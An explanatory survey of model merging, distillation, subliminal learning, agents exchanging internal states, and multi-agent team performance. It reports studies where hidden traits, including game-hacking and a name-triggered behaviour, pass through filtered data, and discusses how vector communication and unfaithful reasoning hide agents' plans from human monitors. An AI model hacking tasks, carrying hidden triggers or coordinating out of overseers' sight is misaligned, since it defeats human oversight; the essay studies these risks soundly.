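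To test a match, the researchers moved gradually from one network's weights to the other's and measured how much the error rose along the way. They call this rise the "loss barrier". If it is zero, every blend of the two networks works about as well as the originals. Matching removed the barrier for networks that recognise handwritten digits. On a harder set of small photographs, it did so only for networks with many more units per layer than usual. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, matching reduced the barrier by 67%.

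Ainsworth and colleagues also tried merging two networks trained on different data. They divided photographs in 100 categories between the networks. Each network saw 80% of the examples from one half of the categories and 20% from the other half. The merged network assigned better probabilities to the right answers than either original did, but it did not choose the right answer more often. It also did worse than a network trained on all the photographs.

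Two networks may differ in how they divide the computation among their units, as well as in the order of those units. One unit in the first may correspond to a mixture of several units in the second, and reordering would not line those up.

To merge many separately trained networks, one extension of the matching method aligns each network in turn with the average of all the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that this average may be a bad network, because those networks haven't yet been aligned with each other. It proposes merging networks in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, and so on, though this takes more computation.

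### Why a common ancestor helps

Models that start from the same trained weights largely avoid the problem of order. If two developers begin with network A, the first unit handles positive numbers in both versions. Suppose one developer's training changes the weights to 1.2 and −1, and the other's changes them to 1 and −1.4. The average is 1.1 and −1.2, a sensible compromise.

*What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (Yadav, Vu and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments that fit this explanation. Networks that had shared the early part of their training could be averaged without losing accuracy, but averaging networks trained entirely separately could ruin their performance.

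Researchers call a model that has had further training on one kind of task a specialist. *Task arithmetic*, which *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced, combines specialists by keeping track of what each one changed. It subtracts the original weights from each specialist's weights, then adds these differences to the original:

w_merged = w₀ + λ Σ (wᵢ − w₀)

Here w₀ stands for the original weights, wᵢ for those of specialist *i*, and the number λ sets how strongly to apply the differences. If there are *n* specialists and λ is 1/*n*, the result is the plain average of their weights. Developers can also subtract a difference to weaken a skill.

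The differences may conflict. In this example, a model has two weights and λ is 1.

| | First weight | Second weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 5 | 5 |
| Tax specialist | 8 | 6 |
| Surgery specialist | 2 | 7 |
| Tax difference | +3 | +1 |
| Surgery difference | −3 | +2 |
| Merged model | 5 | 8 |

The first weight ends up exactly where it started, so the merged model loses the largest change from each specialist's training. The second weight changes more than it did in either specialist. If skill at tax law depended mainly on the first weight, the merged model might be little better at tax law than the original.

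A method called TIES is meant to limit such conflicts. It discards each specialist's smallest changes, which are often noise. For each weight, it then finds whether the specialists' remaining changes add up to an increase or a decrease, and averages only the changes in that direction. If the surgery specialist had lowered the first weight by 2 instead of 3, simple addition would raise the weight by 1, while TIES would raise it by the full 3. This preserves the tax specialist's change but discards the surgery specialist's, so some learning is still lost.

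### How well merging works in large models

Yadav and colleagues ran 384 merges on versions of PaLM-2, a family of Google language models, with 1 billion to 64 billion weights. They trained specialist models in eight kinds of task, such as summarising text and answering multiple-choice questions, and merged two, four, six or eight at a time. They scored each merged model against its specialists, so a score of 1 means the merged model matched the specialists on their own tasks.

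The score depended heavily on the starting model. With specialists built from a basic 8-billion-weight model, merging eight instead of two lowered the score from 0.66 to 0.39. With specialists built from a version already trained to follow instructions, the score fell only from 0.91 to 0.86. Larger models also merged better, and the choice of merging method mattered less for them. Yadav and colleagues suggest that large models have so many spare weights that training different specialists seldom changes the same ones.

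The researchers also compared merging with joint training, in which one model learns all eight kinds of task. On unfamiliar tasks, merging more than six of the larger instruction-following specialists worked better than joint training. On familiar tasks, merged models often did worse than the specialists. The researchers thought merging could become a cheap alternative to joint training if that gap shrank further.

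A larger study followed a year later. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, produced 10,866 merged models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion weights. They used up to nine specialists, covering five branches of mathematics, three sciences and computer programming. They found that the average prediction error follows a simple formula:

L = L∞ + A/(k + b)

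*L* is the error, *k* is the number of specialists and *b* is a small correction. L∞ is the error that would remain however many specialists the developer added, and *A* sets how much merging can reduce the error. Larger models had a lower L∞. With nine specialists, the average error was 0.739 for the smallest model and 0.430 for one with 32 billion weights.

Merging six specialists gave about 90% of the improvement that merging nine gave. If *b* is zero, the second specialist removes half of the error that merging can remove, the sixth removes a thirtieth, and the thousandth removes about a millionth.

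Wang and colleagues report that merging approaches the performance of a single model trained on all nine subjects and takes negligible computing time once the specialists exist. But these specialists were unusually easy to combine, because five of the nine subjects were branches of mathematics and one model, DeepSeek-R1, had written all the solutions they learned from. The main result also concerns how well a merged model predicts text. Scores on practical tests were noisier and often stopped improving sooner, in some cases after about three specialists.

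The formula also implies that a firm with a million specialized copies would not get a model with all of their skills by averaging them equally. As the number of copies grows, the merged model approaches the original plus the average of the copies' changes. If only one of a thousand copies learns to treat a rare disease, an equal average keeps a thousandth of the change it made to its weights. The developer could add that copy's change at full strength, but doing the same for all thousand copies would also add up the conflicts between their changes.

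Neither study comes close to testing this. Wang and colleagues' largest pool had 16 specialist models, including ones for Japanese, Korean and medicine, and the same formula still fitted.

### Distillation, or learning from a teacher's answers

Distillation avoids the problem of mismatched weights because the student model learns from the teacher's outputs, so the two models can differ in size and design.

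In "hard-label" distillation, the teacher writes text and the student learns to predict it. In "soft-label" distillation, the student also learns the probability the teacher gave to every other possible word. If the teacher finishes "The vet examined the…" with "cat", a hard label contains only the word "cat". A soft label might give "cat" 50%, "dog" 40% and "theorem" almost nothing, so the student also learns that "dog" was nearly as likely.

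Human pupils mostly get hard labels. They hear the word the teacher chose, and sometimes a remark about the alternatives. No human teacher could state, after every word, a probability for each of the 50,304 tokens in the vocabulary of Pythia, a family of small language models.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, describe a version in which the student writes a passage and the teacher supplies its probabilities for the next token at each point. The student learns from feedback on its own writing, as a pupil does when a tutor marks an essay. Soft labels still require some common format. When the two models came from different families, the researchers could use only the tokens that both vocabularies represented in the same way.

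Distillation is slower than merging because the student has to train on many examples instead of receiving a finished set of weights. Like human teaching, it also passes on only what the teacher shows in the examples. A surgical model that answers no questions about burns during distillation may teach its student little about them.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also learn things that the examples do not appear to contain. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model can pass on a preference for an animal through lists of numbers, an effect they called *subliminal learning*.

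In the procedure described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They delete every answer that contains anything except numbers, then train a student model on the rest without mentioning cats. In some cases, the student then says "cat" far more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

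Cloud and colleagues found that this worked when teacher and student came from the same base model, but generally not otherwise. For example, a preference for owls did not pass from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

A model with a single weight *w* illustrates why a shared starting point could matter. Suppose the model's preference for a certain number is 2*w*, its preference for cats is 3*w*, and *w* starts at 1. Training the teacher to prefer cats raises *w* to 1.5, which also raises its preference for the number from 2 to 3. A student that starts with the same weight and learns to match the teacher's preference for the number must also raise *w* to 1.5, which raises its preference for cats from 3 to 4.5. In an unrelated model, the weights that affect its preference for the number might not affect its preference for cats.

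*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues from a similar idea that the models *must* share their starting weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether preferences for cats, dogs and tigers transferred between OLMo and Qwen models, in both directions, and concluded that none did.

Tang and colleagues found exceptions. They trained thousands of small student models on number sequences and counted the students whose preference for the target animal became stronger than that of every comparison student. The comparison students were trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

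| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison | Median rise among those students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

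Transfer between unlike models was usually weak, but one pair with different starting weights produced a rise of 61 points, so a shared origin helps a lot but is not strictly required. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap in larger models. After training on the same million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats, a Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama student named them in a few per cent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training.

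The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it appeared when they trained a small set of added weights, a common shortcut called LoRA, but disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. Tang and colleagues saw transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model, so LoRA isn't always necessary. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the student's opening instructions. In one test, a student's answers named wolves 50% of the time with the instructions it had seen in training, but 13% of the time without them.

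In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) transferred more worrying traits than animal preferences between models with the same base. They made a teacher cheat at a computer chess game that it could win only by hacking, for instance by overwriting the pieces' positions. Students trained only on the teacher's number sequences tried to hack in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the untrained model. In another experiment, a teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names, although its training data contained neither names nor French.

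Subliminal learning can also pass on skills, but only in part, so it looks like a poor way to teach them on purpose. Training on a teacher's answers to unrelated questions raised a student's accuracy at counting letters from 27% to 60%, while the teacher's own accuracy was 95%. On a harder task, predicting the outputs of a random neural network, the student learned a useful amount only from soft labels.

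It is more serious as a route for unwanted traits. Developers often train new models on text from older ones, and many would expect that removing anything objectionable makes the text safe. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that preferences could pass between models that handle images, and also warns against checking only the content of the data. Developers need to know which model produced the data and what that model is like.

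Testing the teacher helps, but may not be enough. Tang and colleagues gave teachers a preference for bears by training them on documents that expressed it. When they moved the statements about bears from the end of each document to the start, the teachers were about equally biased, but their students picked up much less of the preference. So two teachers could get the same score on a test for a bad trait and pass on different amounts of it.

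A teacher from another family should usually reduce the risk, though *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites work in which traits passed between families through ordinary prose. Ordinary prose leaves more room for hints that a filter could miss. A firm made of copies would also give up an advantage by choosing an unrelated teacher, since a common ancestor makes models easier to merge as well as making hidden traits easier to transfer.

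### Could human minds be joined?

In 2012 Kaj Sotala and Harri Valpola proposed that people might one day merge their minds, a process they called "mind coalescence". Sotala summarises the idea in his survey of the advantages of digital minds. The process would start with an "exocortex", an implant that connects to the brain and gradually takes over the work of its outer layer, the cortex. Once part of a mind ran on a computer, it could connect to another mind and exchange thoughts directly. People with a common goal might merge completely or form a looser link that strengthened their unity.

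The experiments on neural networks suggest that combining two adults' brains by averaging would not work. Ainsworth and colleagues' networks had identical designs and often learned from identical data, and the researchers could read every weight, yet matching one network's units to the other's did not always work. Two people's brains are not even wired the same way. People share an evolutionary inheritance, but it does not give them a common set of learned connections, as a base model does for the specialist models trained from it.

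Sotala and Valpola's proposal does not depend on averaging, because two minds could keep their own connections and learn to interpret each other's signals. This would be closer to distillation than to merging, and seems more plausible, but it would take time and practice. An exocortex that had learned one brain's signals would have to learn another's from the beginning.

Copies of a single uploaded mind would be much easier to combine. If one copy spent a day studying law and another spent it studying medicine, they would differ only by that day's changes, like two specialist models trained briefly from the same base model. Joining them might only require adding both sets of changes to the original mind, though some changes could cancel out, as they can with models. After many years apart, the copies might be nearly as hard to combine as two strangers.

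## Models that exchange internal states instead of words

Merging and distillation both produce a model with new weights. Models can also work together without changing their weights by sending each other messages, usually in text. For example, a planning agent might write a plan that a second agent reads before starting work. Researchers have also built systems in which one model passes part of its internal state directly to another. People can't do this, because two brains share no format more basic than language.

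### What a word leaves out

A model's internal state includes long lists of numbers, called vectors. To write a token, the model converts a vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks one token. The reader, like a student model in hard-label distillation, sees only the chosen token and not how likely the others were.

A choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up:

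4,096 numbers × 16 bits/number = 65,536 bits

That is almost 4,000 times as much. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of this research, makes a similar comparison and puts the ratio between 1,000 and 10,000.

But the size of a vector, like the size of a file of weights, is a poor measure of how much information the receiver gains. A model calculates its vectors from the text it has read, so a copy that reads the same text can calculate the same vectors. Receiving them would save the copy some work but give it no new information. The comparison is also between one vector and one token, but a written message may contain thousands of tokens.

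### How one model can add to another's cache

As a model reads, each of its layers stores two vectors for every token, called a key and a value. When the model processes a later token, it uses the keys to find which earlier tokens are relevant and draws information from their values. This store, called the KV cache, saves the model from reprocessing the whole text each time it writes a token.

Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, describe a system that lets one model, the "Sharer", change the cache of another, the "Receiver". It has four steps:

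1. Both models read the same question and build their own caches.
2. The system matches up their tokens and layers, since the two models may divide words differently and have different numbers of layers. It pairs the last layers first and works backwards.
3. At each layer, a small network called a fuser takes in both caches and calculates a correction to the Receiver's. A trained switch decides whether to apply the correction at that layer.
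4. The Receiver writes its answer using the corrected cache.

The researchers trained the fuser on 500,000 examples of instructions and answers and left the weights of both models unchanged. For comparison, they had the Sharer write an analysis of each question, which the Receiver read before answering.

In the main tests, the Receiver was a small Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights. The table shows its average accuracy on four sets of multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score about 25%.

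| Sharer | Receiver alone | With the Sharer's text | With the Sharer's cache | Speed compared with text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 37.0% | 42.6% | 48.0% | 3.5 times |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 37.0% | 42.4% | 46.6% | 1.5 times |
| Qwen3 base model, 4 billion weights | 37.0% | 45.8% | 48.8% | 14.4 times |

Using the cache was faster because the Sharer did not have to write anything. In one set of tests with the first pair, writing the analysis took 1.3 seconds on average, while fusing the caches took 0.09 seconds. The last speed-up is unusually large because that Sharer often failed to follow its instructions and took a very long time to write its messages.

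The accuracy figures are harder to interpret, because the fuser had extra training and the text method had none. Fu and colleagues therefore ran two controls. In the first, they trained the Receiver by itself on the same data, and it averaged 41.5%. In the second, they trained a fuser with a second copy of the Receiver as the Sharer, and the Receiver averaged 46.4%. Using a different model as the Sharer raised the average only to 48.0%. So about 9.5 of the 11 points that the Receiver gained with the first Sharer did not depend on another model's knowledge.

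The gains were also smaller for larger Receivers, which already knew more of what the Sharer could tell them.

### Designs that need less training

Copies of one model don't need a fuser. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) explains that copies can use each other's caches directly, while different models generally need some translation.

Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, use this to build teams of models that work almost entirely without words. In one version of their system, LatentMAS, four copies of a model act as planner, critic, refiner and solver, and only the solver writes text. The planner reads the question, then feeds its final vector back in as its next input instead of turning it into a token. A small adjustment first makes the vector resemble an ordinary input. The planner repeats this up to 80 times and passes its whole cache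 to the critic, which does the same.

This version was on average 2.8% more accurate than a similar team that exchanged text, and about four times as fast, on tests of mathematics, science, medicine, common sense and programming. The results varied between tests. On school mathematics problems, LatentMAS scored 1.5 points higher than the text team with an 8-billion-weight model but 1.6 points lower with a 4-billion-weight one. On a 30-question mathematics competition, its 3.4-point lead with the larger model was a difference of one question.

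Zou and colleagues also calculate that, under certain assumptions, silent reasoning could be 377 times as efficient as written reasoning in the 8-billion-weight model, but the measured gain in speed was far smaller.

In *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, Ramesh and Li (2025) pass on much less, only a single vector. They pause the receiving model after its 26th layer, replace its vector for the last token of the prompt with the sender's, and let it continue as usual. In one test, the sender reads that someone is at a certain landmark, and the receiver has to name the country. Copies of one model using this method did almost as well as a single model that had all the information, and better than copies that exchanged text.

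| Design | What the sender passes on | Can the models differ? | Extra training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cache-to-Cache | A cache, through a fuser | Yes | A fuser for each pair |
| LatentMAS | A whole cache | No | None |
| Single vector | One vector from a middle layer | Yes, with a translation step | None for copies, a translation step for other pairs |

All three designs need access to the internal states of both models. Developers can get this for their own models and for models with published weights, but not for a rival's model that they can reach only through a text interface.

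In each of these comparisons, the text method used more computation, so extra computation while answering can't explain why the new methods did better. Ramesh and Li, for example, report gains of up to 27% over text with less than a quarter of the computation. But the text teams may have written more than they needed to. The comparisons don't show how well those teams would have done with short messages and the same time limit, so the evidence is stronger for a gain in speed than for a gain in ability.

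Newer designs may improve on these results. In *J-Comm* (2026), two agents running Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on a mathematics test with a new method and 86.8% with LatentMAS. A third method, StateBridge, did better than both on difficult science questions.

### Does sharing internal states end misunderstanding?

Patel predicts that AIs that communicate through internal states will have "approximately no miscommunication, ever again." Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested what such messages convey by giving the receiver a cache the sender had made for a different question. If the receiver was using the sender's thoughts about the question, this swap should have made it less accurate.

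In one experiment, the sender read four invented statements about who kept which code word, and the receiver, which had not seen them, had to say who kept a particular word. Using LatentMAS, copies of Qwen3-8B answered all 1,500 questions correctly. When the sender read irrelevant statements instead, accuracy fell to 24%, about the same as guessing. When the receiver was given the internal state from a different question, accuracy fell to 11%, because it often gave the answer to that question.

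The receiver answered every question correctly when it got these facts through the cache, and also when the researchers put them in its prompt as text. With Mistral-Nemo, a model with 12 billion weights, it answered almost every question correctly from text but only 85% from the cache. This shows that information can get lost even between identical models. The text was an exact copy of the facts, so the result doesn't show how well a summary written by the sender would have worked.

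Cache-to-Cache did much worse. The receiver got about 23% of the questions right whether or not it had the correct cache. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) points out that Cache-to-Cache assumes both models have read the same text, so the test went beyond what the method was designed for.

Cheng and colleagues then used ordinary exam questions, which the receiver could often answer alone. Across seven combinations of Qwen3 models and tests, the right cache raised accuracy by at most about 1.5 points over the wrong one. The researchers ruled out a benefit as large as 2.8 points, a margin they based on the gain Zou and colleagues had reported over text. On medical questions, blanking out the cache lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but swapping in the wrong one lowered it by only 0.4. The receiver benefited from having a well-formed cache but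 made little use of what the sender had computed about the question.

In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) found a larger benefit on harder mathematics problems. Passing on a cache improved a 4-billion-weight model's accuracy by 15 points. When the cache came from a different problem, accuracy still improved by 8.3 points, so the other 6.7 points depended on having the right problem's cache.

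Accurate transfer also doesn't correct the sender's errors. Fu and colleagues found cases in which the Sharer misread the context and led the Receiver to a wrong answer. A written argument can also mislead, but a reader can check its steps.

Patel's prediction is most plausible for copies of one model that pass on facts they have read. As Sotala noted, such copies already share their concepts, so they have less misunderstanding to remove. After months of specialising, copies might be less able to use each other's caches because their weights would no longer match.

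### Can a narrow channel help?

In a footnote, Patel instead favours discrete symbols, because he sees having to compress a message as useful. He adds that the symbols need not be human words.

Some experiments support a version of this. Liu, Lamb and colleagues (2021), in *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication*, made the parts of a neural network communicate through a shared list of symbols. In one of their examples, a message consists of 15 symbols from a list of 30, so it carries at most 15 × log₂(30), or about 74 bits. Networks with this restriction performed better in situations unlike those in their training.

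One possible reason is that rounding a signal to the nearest symbol removes small differences that don't matter. Similarly, people understand each other when they use the word "cat", although each has met different cats. *Adaptive Discrete Communication Bottlenecks with Dynamic Vector Quantization* (2022) later reported better results when the network could adjust how narrow the channel was, including in communication between separate agents.

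Other experiments found no such benefit. In *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks* (2023), networks that described images to each other were significantly less accurate with symbols than with vectors. The researchers suspected that symbols made training harder, because gradients can't pass back through a choice between symbols.

Resnick, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning*, expected that too wide a channel would discourage agents from inventing a language with reusable parts. They found evidence that a channel could be too narrow for such a language to emerge, but none that it could be too wide.

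A channel with no spare capacity also caused problems in *From Signals to Structure* (2026), where language-model agents had to agree on signals for objects. With eight objects and eight signals, every object needed its own signal, and many runs got stuck. If two objects ended up with the same signal, neither could be given an unused one. Extra signals made such mistakes easier to repair.

The experiments most relevant to Patel's firm compress the caches that language models exchange. *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (Li, An and Du, 2026) kept only 10% to 20% of the portion of each LatentMAS cache that came from the agent's prompt. Accuracy stayed close to the full version's on nine tests and was higher on several. *LatCom* (2026) compressed the messages to a fixed size and scored slightly higher than LatentMAS on average, though not on every task.

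These results suggest that much of a full cache is unnecessary, and that leaving some of it out can occasionally help. They only weakly support the idea that compression produces insight. They also aren't evidence that words work better than internal states, since the compressed messages are still vectors.

### What people can no longer read

The strongest reason to keep agents communicating in words may be that people can read the messages. Liu considers this essential for finding faults, reviewing safety and working with people. For example, a supervisor could see in a text log that one agent told another to skip a test, but would see only millions of unexplained numbers in a log of vectors.

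Tools can recover part of the meaning of these internal states. Zou and colleagues added a "debug mode" to LatentMAS that turns an agent's silent steps into text. The Jacobian lens, described earlier, can also put parts of an internal state into words, but only concepts that correspond to single tokens. With either tool, a supervisor needs some way to know what the translation left out.

The same concern applies to the reasoning that a model writes for itself before it answers. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and many other researchers from AI companies, universities and other institutes argued for keeping this reasoning readable, because people or other software can search it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. A model often has to write out intermediate steps on hard problems, so some of its planning appears in words. A model that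 feeds vectors back into itself, as the agents in LatentMAS do, no longer has to write those steps. Korbak and colleagues urged developers to consider how a new design would affect people's ability to monitor models.

A model's written reasoning does not always accurately show how it reached its answer, though. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to answer a question, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Readable text can help supervisors notice a problem, but they may still miss it.

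Liu describes a compromise in which agents exchange vectors with each other but give final answers and explanations in text. This would keep much of the gain in speed, but supervisors would see a conclusion without the discussion that led to it. If agents made a harmful plan together, the evidence would be in vectors that nobody could read.

Researchers have released the code for LatentMAS and Cache-to-Cache, so anyone can run them on models with published weights, but no commercial product is publicly known to use such channels between agents. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* states in passing that deployed systems coordinate only through natural language, but a company could have copies of its own model exchange internal states without announcing it. Companies do commonly reuse caches so that a model doesn't have to reprocess the same long document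 for every request. Liu treats this as a separate practice because its purpose is to avoid repeating work, not to pass ideas between agents.

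## Teams of AI agents: how much more copies achieve

A developer with one capable agent and enough chips can soon run a thousand copies of it. A thousand copies rarely achieve a thousand times as much as one, partly because some of the work has to be done in order and partly because the copies tend to make the same mistakes.

### What more workers can't speed up

By Amdahl's law, the serial part of a job limits how much faster extra workers can finish it. The table shows how this limit changes with the share of the job they can do in parallel.

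| Share of the job done in parallel | 10 workers | 1,000 workers | 1 million workers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.8 times faster | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

A team of 1,000 would speed up a job far more by raising the share done in parallel from 90% to 99% than by hiring another 999,000 workers. Making the workers faster also shortens the serial part, which adding workers doesn't do. If each of the 1,000 works ten times as fast, the team finishes a job that is 90% parallel 99 times as fast as one worker at the original speed.

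These figures assume that the job stays the same size. Extra workers can also take on a bigger job, a point Sotala credits to John Gustafson, and copies are better at expanding a project than at finishing it sooner. Suppose a review of medical research takes one day to plan and nine days to read. A thousand agents could finish it in just over a day. Or they could take the full ten days and read a thousand times as many papers, which is about 900 times as much work in total.

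Some of the serial part involves no thinking. The writer Kevin Kelly calls the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism". In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, he notes that experiments on living cells take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Simulations can help researchers discard bad ideas, but they run faster than reality only by leaving something out, so researchers still have to test the simulations against reality.

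Anthropic says that even an AI that designs its own successors could not learn any sooner what a drug does over decades of use, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

However, better thinking can reduce the number of experiments. Suppose a ten-year research programme consists of four years of thinking and six one-year trials, each of which depends on the last. Instant thinking would cut it to six years. If that thinking also showed that three of the trials were unnecessary, the programme would take three years. Kelly himself expects AI to speed up discovery significantly. His argument rules out instant progress, but we can't use it to estimate how much faster science could go.

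People can be the slow step too. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The two headlines give different figures for how much of the code Claude writes, but Amdahl's law uses the share of working time, which neither gives. If writing code used to fill half of an engineer's day and now takes no time, she can get through at most twice as much work.

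### One agent or several?

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compared single agents with small teams. They gave both the same tools, instructions and total reasoning budget, so that a team could not do better just by reasoning more. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations.

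The teams were organised in four ways. Agents in an "independent" team worked alone, and the system joined their results without comparing them. A "centralised" team had a coordinator that handed out work and checked what came back. Members of a "decentralised" team debated with each other. A "hybrid" team had a coordinator and also let the other agents talk among themselves.

The table shows a single agent's success rate and the relative change in that rate with the best and worst kinds of team.

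| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Working at a computer's command line | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Averaged over everything, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but that average hides very large differences between tasks.

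Financial analysis suited teams because the agents could investigate different things at the same time. For a question about a merger, one agent read the news and regulatory announcements, another read the companies' official filings, and a third assessed the effect on operations. A single agent had to do these tasks one after another and ran out of budget before it had looked at much.

Teams of agents were poorly suited to Minecraft, a game in which players build objects from blocks. A single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the blocks into place and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check which blocks were available, although every agent could already see them. Only the third agent did anything useful, and the messages between the agents used up the budget.

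Single agents took 7.2 turns per task on average, while centralised teams took 27.7 and hybrid teams 44.3. From these averages, Kim and colleagues estimated how the number of turns grows with the number of agents:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

The formula predicts about 157 turns for a team of ten. With the average budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens, each turn would get only about 30, roughly one sentence. Kim and colleagues conclude that a team with a fixed budget has too little reasoning per agent with more than three or four members. Their own test of larger teams doesn't fit this well, since teams running Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fairly weak model, kept improving up to seven agents.

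At the assumed speed of 100 tokens a second, 4,800 tokens take 48 seconds to write. A coordinator that takes half a minute is a large overhead in a one-minute job, but it would hardly matter in a job that lasts a week. The agents also communicated in text, and the researchers note that exchanging internal states directly might reduce the overhead.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks. They call this their most robust result, but the effect was no longer clearly significant in their statistical model after they corrected for running many tests or allowed for having only six sets of tasks. The finding may still be right, because an agent that seldom fails leaves little for other agents to improve.

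The researchers also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of the extra work that coordination failures caused, not failure rates. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

### Paying for more thought

A fixed-budget comparison is the right test for someone deciding how to organise a given amount of computation. But copying is attractive mainly because it lets a developer apply far more computation to a problem at once.

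Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a team in which a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 planned the research and gave parts of it to subagents running Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model. The subagents searched at the same time and reported back. On the company's internal test, the team did 90.2% better than Claude Opus 4 alone. Both were asked to list the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500 share index. The team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

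The 90.2% is a relative gain, so it could mean a rise from 20% to 38% or from 40% to 76%. The team also used much more computation. In Anthropic's data, a single agent typically used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a team used about 15 times as many as a chat, so a team used nearly four times as many as a single agent.

Anthropic thinks teams work mainly because they use more tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens explained 80% of the variation in performance. But upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4 helped more than giving the older model twice as many tokens.

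Teams have two advantages over a single agent with a larger budget. Each subagent has its own context, so together they can work through more material than fits in one context. They also finish sooner. Anthropic found that searching in parallel cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%. However, the company said in 2025 that teams were a poor fit for most programming tasks, because the parts depend too much on each other.

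Hardware costs limit how many copies are worth running, even though copying the weights is cheap. Sotala cites the economist Robin Hanson, who argued that owners would keep copying a digital worker until one more copy would earn only enough to pay for its hardware. If each extra agent adds less than the one before, a company will reach that point sooner.

### Misunderstandings between identical agents

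Early versions of Anthropic's research system sometimes started 50 subagents to answer a simple question. When the lead agent told its subagents only to "research the semiconductor shortage", one studied the 2021 car chip shortage while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Anthropic reduced such problems by teaching the lead agent to give each subagent a clear goal and boundaries.

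*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,642 records of agent teams from seven publicly available systems. Failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7% across the systems. Experts studied an initial set of records to identify 14 kinds of fault, then a language model labelled the faults in the remaining records. Design problems, such as agents that ignored their assigned role or didn't recognise when to stop, made up 44.2% of the faults. Problems between agents, such as withholding information or ignoring what another agent had said, made up 32.3%. The remaining 23.5% were failures to check the work properly.

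In one case, a supervising agent told another agent to log in to a phone app with an email address. The second agent read the app's instructions, which required a phone number, but didn't pass this on. It reported only that the login details were wrong, the supervisor didn't ask why, and they kept failing. Both agents ran on GPT-4o, so they had the same weights. Sotala expected copies to misunderstand each other less because they share concepts, but these two failed because only one had read the instructions.

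Better organisation can help, as it does in human groups. In the ChatDev system, agents play the staff of a software company. The agent playing the product chief sometimes ended a discussion before the one playing the chief executive had agreed. When Cemri and colleagues gave the chief executive the final say, the success rate rose by 9.4%.

These failure rates don't show that single agents would have done better, because they were measured only in teams. Most of the records also came from older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a newer classification of communication failures, meant to help developers detect them early. It covers only discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often discussion corrects a mistake.

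### Why a thousand copies may count as three

Another way to use copies is to give them all the same question and combine their answers. This works well if their errors are independent, because guesses that are too high and too low tend to cancel out, but much less well if the copies tend to be wrong in the same direction.

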